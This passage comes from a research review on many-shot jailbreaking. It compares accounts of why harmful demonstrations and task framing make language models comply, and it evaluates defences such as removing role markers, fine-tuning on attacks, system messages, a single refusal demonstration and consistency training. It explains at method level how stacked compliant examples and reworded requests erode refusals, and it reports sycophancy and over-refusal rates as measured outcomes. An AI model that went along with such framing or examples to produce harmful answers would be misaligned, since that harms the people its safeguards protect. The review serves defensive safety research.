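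This suggests that a task name matters most for requests that are safe but look dangerous. For a plainly harmful request, the model would use the same refusal direction whatever the task, which is evidence against the idea that a task name disguises the harm. However, the name could still weaken the refusal signal by reducing how far the request moves along that direction.

The study also compared different tasks rather than different labels for the same task. Four of the five tasks counted as harmless by definition, so the refusals of harmful requests covered a narrower range than the over-refusals. Maskey and colleagues warn that a probe separating the two kinds of refusal may have detected differences in wording, because the prompts came from different datasets. The same problem could affect the task probe, because each task had its own standard instruction. All the results come from one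 model with 8 billion parameters.

### A failed attempt to steer the effect of framing

Liu and colleagues looked for an internal counterpart to their behavioural finding that harmful text affects answers to harmless questions mainly when the prompt invites the model to continue it. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, whose activations are available, and calculated a direction from four conditions:

(harmful text with a continuation request − harmful text without one) − (safe text with a continuation request − safe text without one)

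The subtraction removes any effect the request has regardless of content. The researchers fitted the direction on half of their questions and tested it on the other half. The same difference, measured along the direction, was 24.7 for finance (95% interval 9.7 to 39.7). A direction fitted on finance also worked for extreme sports, and it separated the conditions better than 100 random directions.

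Steering along the direction did not control the model's behaviour. With a continuation request and no steering, 20.3% of answers were misaligned. Steering against the direction lowered this to 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8% at increasing strengths. At the greatest strength, random directions gave 6% to 22%, so the chosen direction did no better than random ones. Steering towards the direction should have increased misalignment but lowered it to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues therefore make no causal claim about the direction.

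The paper attributes the signal to the condition that combined harmful text with a continuation request, but its averages for harmful text are 235.8 without the request and 232.4 with it. If these averages come from the same data as the difference of 24.7, the request lowered the signal by 3.4 with harmful text and by about 28 with safe text. Most of the difference would then come from the drop with safe text.

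Framing could still have an internal cause despite this failure, since the relevant activity might lie in another layer or involve several directions. But the result is a reason for caution about the proposed test of renaming, because a signal that closely follows a label may have no effect on the model's decision.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have recorded a model's harm and refusal signals while varying the task name separately from the mapping shown in the examples. Such a study would present the same harmful requests under a plain task name and a disguising one, each with compliant examples, refusing examples or no examples. It would measure the harm signal at the end of the request, the refusal signal just before the answer, and both again during the answer.

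Under the disguise account, the new name should lower the harm signal even without examples, and compliance should rise most where that signal falls most. Under the mapping account, the harm signal should stay high with either name, even when compliant examples raise compliance. If compliant examples themselves lowered the harm signal, this comparison would not clearly distinguish the two accounts.

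Researchers could then test the cause by copying the activations that signal harm from a run with the plain name into a run with the disguising name. If the model refused again, the name had probably worked by hiding the harm. If it still complied, the name or the examples must have acted at a later stage.

These tests require access to a model's activations. Outside researchers can run them on open models, but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where Liu and colleagues found the largest effect of framing.

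## Tests of defences and what they say about the cause

Researchers test a defence by changing the prompt or the model and checking whether harmful answers become rarer. The results can also give evidence about why the model complied. If the label account is right, developers should neutralise the names, role markers and framing that make compliance seem expected. If the mapping account is right, they should train models on prompts full of compliant examples, add counter-examples, or limit what a model can learn from examples.

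### Removing role markers and training on attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested one defence of each kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first removed genuine role markers from the text a user submits, so the harmful exchanges stayed in the prompt, but only as ordinary text inside the user's message.

The second defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some showed an assistant repeatedly answering harmful questions or insulting the user, then refusing or being polite in its final reply. The others were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which the researchers included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

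The tests used three sets of harmful questions and one set of insults. The third set of questions had 28 examples, and the other sets had 48. Only the first set of questions and the insults came from the same sources as the training data. The table shows the percentage of the model's replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

| Test set | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
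|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Removing the markers nearly eliminated harmful answers but not insults, although a second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rated 46% of those replies appropriate, compared with the first judge's 27%. Fine-tuning worked so well on all four sets that the replies can't show whether adding the other defence helps. The researchers therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to an inappropriate reply. With the maximum number of examples, the two defences together made that reply least likely in three sets and tied with fine-tuning alone in the fourth.

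The results for harmful questions seem to support the label account, because removing the markers changes the framing but not the wording of the examples. However, Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that such a small model partly failed to recognise the altered text as a conversation. If so, the defence also hid the mapping from requests to answers, and a larger model might still find it. The results for insults are evidence against the label account, because each added example raised the probability of an insult at about the same rate with or without genuine markers.

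The fine-tuning results fit the mapping account better. Fine-tuning worked whether or not the markers were present, and it carried over to questions from new sources. It also seems to have been selective, because the model could still learn from harmless examples. In one test, the model had to infer from up to 64 examples how to turn a string of digits into the words "even" and "odd", and it did about as well as before fine-tuning. However, the model may have learned to recognise prompts that look like attacks, which would not require any change in how it uses examples.

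Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary use. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which is not a significant difference. The judges noticed a change in style, though. When they compared replies to long ordinary conversations side by side, they preferred the original model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one about 20% of the time.

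Ackerman and Panickssery also steered the model's activations along directions that separate user text from assistant text, to change how it represented the authorship of the examples. Weak steering had no effect on compliance, and strong steering disrupted ordinary learning from examples as well. In another variant, they trained the model to predict the harmful answers inside the user's message, hoping it would learn to distinguish such text from its own replies. This was very effective, which suggests that authorship matters, but they abandoned it because it might also have taught the model to behave badly.

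### Slope and starting point

Earlier work by Anil and colleagues had found that fine-tuning made compliance less likely at the start but did not change how fast it grew with more examples. To see why the growth matters more, suppose that the model's loss on a harmful reply, which falls as the reply becomes more probable, follows a power law in the number of examples, N:

loss = C × N^(−s)

C is the loss after one example, and s is the steepness of the fall. If the model starts to comply when the loss reaches a threshold T, the number of examples needed is

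N* = (C/T)^(1/s)

With invented values of C = 4, T = 1 and s = 0.5, this takes 16 examples. Doubling C raises the number to 64, while halving s instead raises it to 256. A larger C only delays compliance, as a lower prior does in the Bayesian formula. But if s is zero, no number of examples is enough.

In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, fine-tuning flattened or slightly reversed the slope in three of the four sets. A downward slope remained on the first set of harmful questions. The researchers estimate that the model would begin to give harmful answers there after about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the longest prompt they could use. The estimate is rough, and models that accept hundreds of thousands of tokens would be less protected by the same slope. Training on longer series of examples might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

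The slope also gives some evidence about the cause. In the Bayesian models, a defence that lowers the prior for compliance shifts the whole curve, while one that reduces the weight of the examples flattens it. With the markers removed, fine-tuning changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to +0.005 per doubling of the number of examples, but the starting value stayed at 0.37. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have reduced the weight of the examples, which is what a defence should do if the mapping account is right. The comparison with the Bayesian formula is loose, however, because both figures describe the logarithm of the loss, not log odds.

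### A system message that marks text as evidence

Liu and colleagues tested a defence based on framing. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro harmful answers and a request to continue in the same way. In half of the trials, they added a system message that described the harmful text as untrusted evidence. The user's message was identical in both conditions.

| Subject and wording of the request | No system message | With system message |
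|---|---|---|
| Finance, plain | 53.3% | 0% |
| Finance, reworded | 40.0% | 0% |
| Extreme sports, plain | 49.5% | 0% |
| Extreme sports, reworded | 56.2% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of 105 answers that were misaligned. With no misaligned answers in 105, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

To check whether the system message also stopped the model from using the untrusted block, the researchers asked it to find a verification code that appeared only there, while another instruction in the prompt was meant to make it give a false one. With the system message, the model found the code in all 64 trials of every condition. Without the message, one such instruction cut its success to 15 in 64. The model could still use the text as information, so the message didn't work by making it ignore the block altogether.

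This is good evidence that a description can block the effect of harmful text. It doesn't show that the description has to change how the model interprets the examples, because the system message both labelled the text as evidence and gave the model an instruction with higher priority than the request to continue. A system message that told the model to behave well, without mentioning evidence, might have worked too.

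In a second version, tags inside the user's message marked the text as untrusted data in both conditions. With the tags but no system message, the plain request produced 47.6% misaligned answers for finance and 49.5% for sports. The reworded request produced 16.2% and 13.3%, far less than without tags. Marking text as untrusted in the user's message may therefore be enough to weaken some requests but not others. Adding the system message also reduced all four rates to zero in this version.

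The test didn't include optimised attacks or attacks spread over several turns. Like the framing experiments, it measured bad answers to harmless questions, not overridden refusals.

### One demonstration of refusal

If models comply because the examples show harmful requests receiving helpful answers, an example of a refusal should weaken the pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. They put it at the end of the prompt, after the user's request.

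The table shows how often four models gave unsafe answers after 32 harmful examples. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and an automatic classifier judged the answers.

| Model | No defence | One refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

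The undefended rates are uncertain, since elsewhere the paper gives 22.0% for Qwen with 32 examples and 39.5% only with 256. The defence would still have a large effect if the lower figure were right. It also worked with longer prompts, keeping Llama's rate at about 4% or below with up to 256 harmful examples.

The added example had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's average score over seven tests of general ability and long-document tasks fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Qwen's rate on the second test doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. By contrast, another defence that fine-tuned Llama raised the model's refusals of harmless requests on the first test to 28.0%.

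This seems to support the mapping account, because the defence adds a counter-example without changing the task description. But if all examples count equally, a single refusal shouldn't outweigh 32 compliant answers. The refusal's effect also depended heavily on its position in the prompt.

| Position of the refusal | Unsafe answers from Llama | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 0 |
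| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | −0.23 |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | −0.86 |
| After the user's request | 4.2% | −3.68 |

In log odds, the same refusal had about 16 times as much effect at the end as at the start. Part of this difference could be because models give more weight to later examples, but the refusal at the end was also the only one that came after the user's request. Putting it immediately before the request would separate the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not report that condition. A rival defence that inserted ten safe examples into the prompt lowered Llama's rate only to 55.0%, so the number of refusals seems to matter less than their position.

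In all four models, the defence also reduced to 0% the success rate of two attacks that build up gradually over a conversation. One of these attacks had succeeded every time against GPT-4o on another set of requests. Neither attack depends on a long series of prepared examples, so the added refusal may simply make models more likely to refuse, whatever caused them to comply. If so, the defence's success is weak evidence about how the harmful examples worked.

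Chen and colleagues explain the defence by comparing examples in a prompt to fine-tuning. They argue that each harmful example moves the model's activations a little further from the region associated with refusal, and that the added refusal moves them back. They found some evidence for the first effect in Llama and Qwen. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, the activations for the same request moved from the side typical of harmful prompts to the side typical of harmless ones.

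This movement would count against the mapping account if it meant the examples had hidden the harm in the request. But the researchers measured it at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal clearest, so it may reflect the decision to comply. The researchers also fitted their axes to harmful and harmless prompts without separating harm from refusal.

The second part of the paper's explanation, that the added refusal changes the activations in the tokens of the user's request, needs correcting. Later text cannot affect earlier tokens, so an example placed after the request can only affect the tokens that follow the example, just before the model writes its answer. Chen and colleagues leave the question of attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

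### Safety prompts combined with examples

A defence can combine a description with examples, so researchers can test whether the description changes the examples' effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two safety prompts in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. One described the model's role as a safe and harmless assistant, and the other described its task as giving safe answers. Both told the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested each prompt without examples, with three ordinary questions and answers, and with three refusals of harmful requests.

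They then tested small open models on 520 harmful requests, each rewritten in six ways known to get past refusals. Both prompts worked well on their own. Qwen3-8B, for instance, gave safe answers 75.6% of the time with no defence, 98.8% with the role prompt and 93.1% with the task prompt. The next table shows how much the examples changed the rate of safe answers, averaged over the same five models.

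| Examples added | Role prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary answers | +0.1 points | −6.6 points |
| Three refusals | −0.9 points | −8.7 points |

The paper concludes that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, and reports average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for the role prompt. Those averages exclude a model that reasons before it answers, which became less safe with every combination, but the task prompt averages include it. Across all four of the study's collections of requests, the average changes were slightly negative for the role prompt too. The results better support the conclusion that the examples did more harm under the task prompt than under the role prompt.

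Results varied a lot between models. The largest gain under the role prompt was 4.5 points. Under the task prompt, ordinary answers lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's rate by 21.2 points, from 96.5% to 75.3%, which was the largest loss, but raised Qwen3-8B's rate by 4.7 points.

These results partly support the label account, because the same examples had different effects under different descriptions. They also count against a simple version of the mapping account, which predicts that three examples of refusing harmful requests should make refusal more likely under either prompt. Under the task prompt, those examples made four of the five models less safe. The researchers used only one wording of each prompt, so the difference may come from the particular words rather than from describing a role or a task.

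Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce the assistant's role but draw attention away from a task instruction. They didn't measure attention, and their argument is incomplete because the role and task descriptions are both in the system prompt and are about the same length, so extra text should dilute them about equally. The study shows how examples interact with a safety prompt, but it doesn't test a safety prompt against a series of harmful examples, because its attacks rewrote requests instead of demonstrating compliance. It reports mistaken refusals for each model, but not how the added examples changed them.

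### Consistency training

Models often refuse a plain request but comply when someone adds the right wording. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to the altered request as it would to the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to this problem and to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. They tested two versions of the training on Google's Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash models.

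In the output version, the researchers fine-tune the model to give the altered request the same answer it already gave to the plain one. The activation version instead trains the model, without using answers, to process the shared part of the two prompts in the same way. It does this by reducing the squared difference between the model's activations on the altered request and the original model's activations on the plain one. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally without lowering scores on a general knowledge test, but the output version was better at preventing compliance with harmful requests.

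Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help by copying activations from a plain question into a run where the user had suggested a wrong answer. Copying them at every layer raised the share of answers in which Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%, while copying them at one middle layer raised it to only 65%. So the suggestion affected the answer through many layers. A task name might also work through many layers, which would make its effect hard to find with a single direction.

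Fine-tuning on fixed answers can teach a model to recognise the altered prompts it saw in training and little else. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own answers during training instead. The model being trained, called the student, sees the altered request x̃, and a frozen copy, the teacher, sees the plain request x. For each token y in the student's answer, training reduces

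log p_student(y | x̃) − log p_teacher(y | x)

where both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. If the student gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the difference is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes that word less likely. The teacher never has to write a model answer.

Han and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Without a defence, the rewritten requests succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. After either kind of consistency training, they succeeded at most 4% of the time. The researchers then trained an attacking model separately against each defended model. It succeeded about 97% of the time against undefended models, about 5% on average against the fine-tuning version and almost never against the new one. (The abstract gives the fine-tuning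 version a defence rate of 87%, which would mean 13% of attacks succeeded, so the size of the advantage is unclear.)

The choice of method made more difference to ordinary abilities. With the fine-tuning version, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, and refused many more harmless requests. With the new version, the model kept much more of its ability. A model can therefore give few harmful answers partly because it has become less useful in general.

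Consistency training does not strongly support either account of demonstrations. Han and colleagues' attacks reworded a request, for example as fiction, and did not include a series of compliant answers. The models refused the plain requests, so the added wording must have contributed to compliance. But the training taught them to ignore all of that wording at once, so it can't show which part mattered. Extending the method to examples would also require care, because a model that ignored every example in its prompt could no longer learn from useful ones.

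### Does a successful defence identify a cause?

If compliance requires both an inviting label and compliant examples, removing either one will prevent it. A researcher who tested only one of these defences would see it work and conclude that the removed element causes compliance, missing that the other is also necessary.

The problem remains when the two contributions simply add up. In the earlier invented example, a model's log odds of compliance were −6 with no label or examples. The label added 2, and 16 examples added 4. Suppose a developer instead keeps both and adds a firm safety instruction that lowers the log odds by 4.

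| Change to the prompt | Log odds | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Remove the label | −2 | 11.9% |
| Remove the examples | −4 | 1.8% |
| Keep both, add the instruction | −4 | 1.8% |

The instruction works as well as removing the examples, but its absence didn't cause the compliance in any useful sense. Liu and colleagues' system message and Chen and colleagues' added refusal might likewise counter the effect of the harmful text without undoing whatever produced that effect.

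A defence that fails can be more informative than one that succeeds, provided it removed what it was meant to remove. Insults became more likely at the same rate without genuine role markers, so those markers can't have been necessary for the examples to work. The same defence's success with harmful questions is harder to interpret, because removing the markers may also have made the examples unreadable to a small model.

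A successful defence is better evidence about the cause when it changes the model's response to examples in a specific way. Fine-tuning on attacks flattened the slope of the response to harmful examples but left learning from harmless ones intact. A general increase in refusals would more likely have moved the starting point. Among these defences, this result is the strongest evidence for the mapping account, but it comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the training prompts always combined harmful examples with an assistant-like format.

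Consistency training could provide a sharper test if researchers applied it to one factor at a time. They could train one copy of a model to give the same answers under different task names, with the examples held fixed, and another to give the same answers with and without compliant examples, with the name held fixed. They would then test each copy with an inviting name and a neutral one, both with and without compliant examples. If the first copy still complied after new compliant examples under a neutral name, the names would not be necessary. If the second still complied when given an inviting name alone, the examples would not be necessary. The researchers would also have to check each copy's refusals of plain requests and its ability to learn from harmless examples, since a model that had merely become more cautious would also refuse in both cases.
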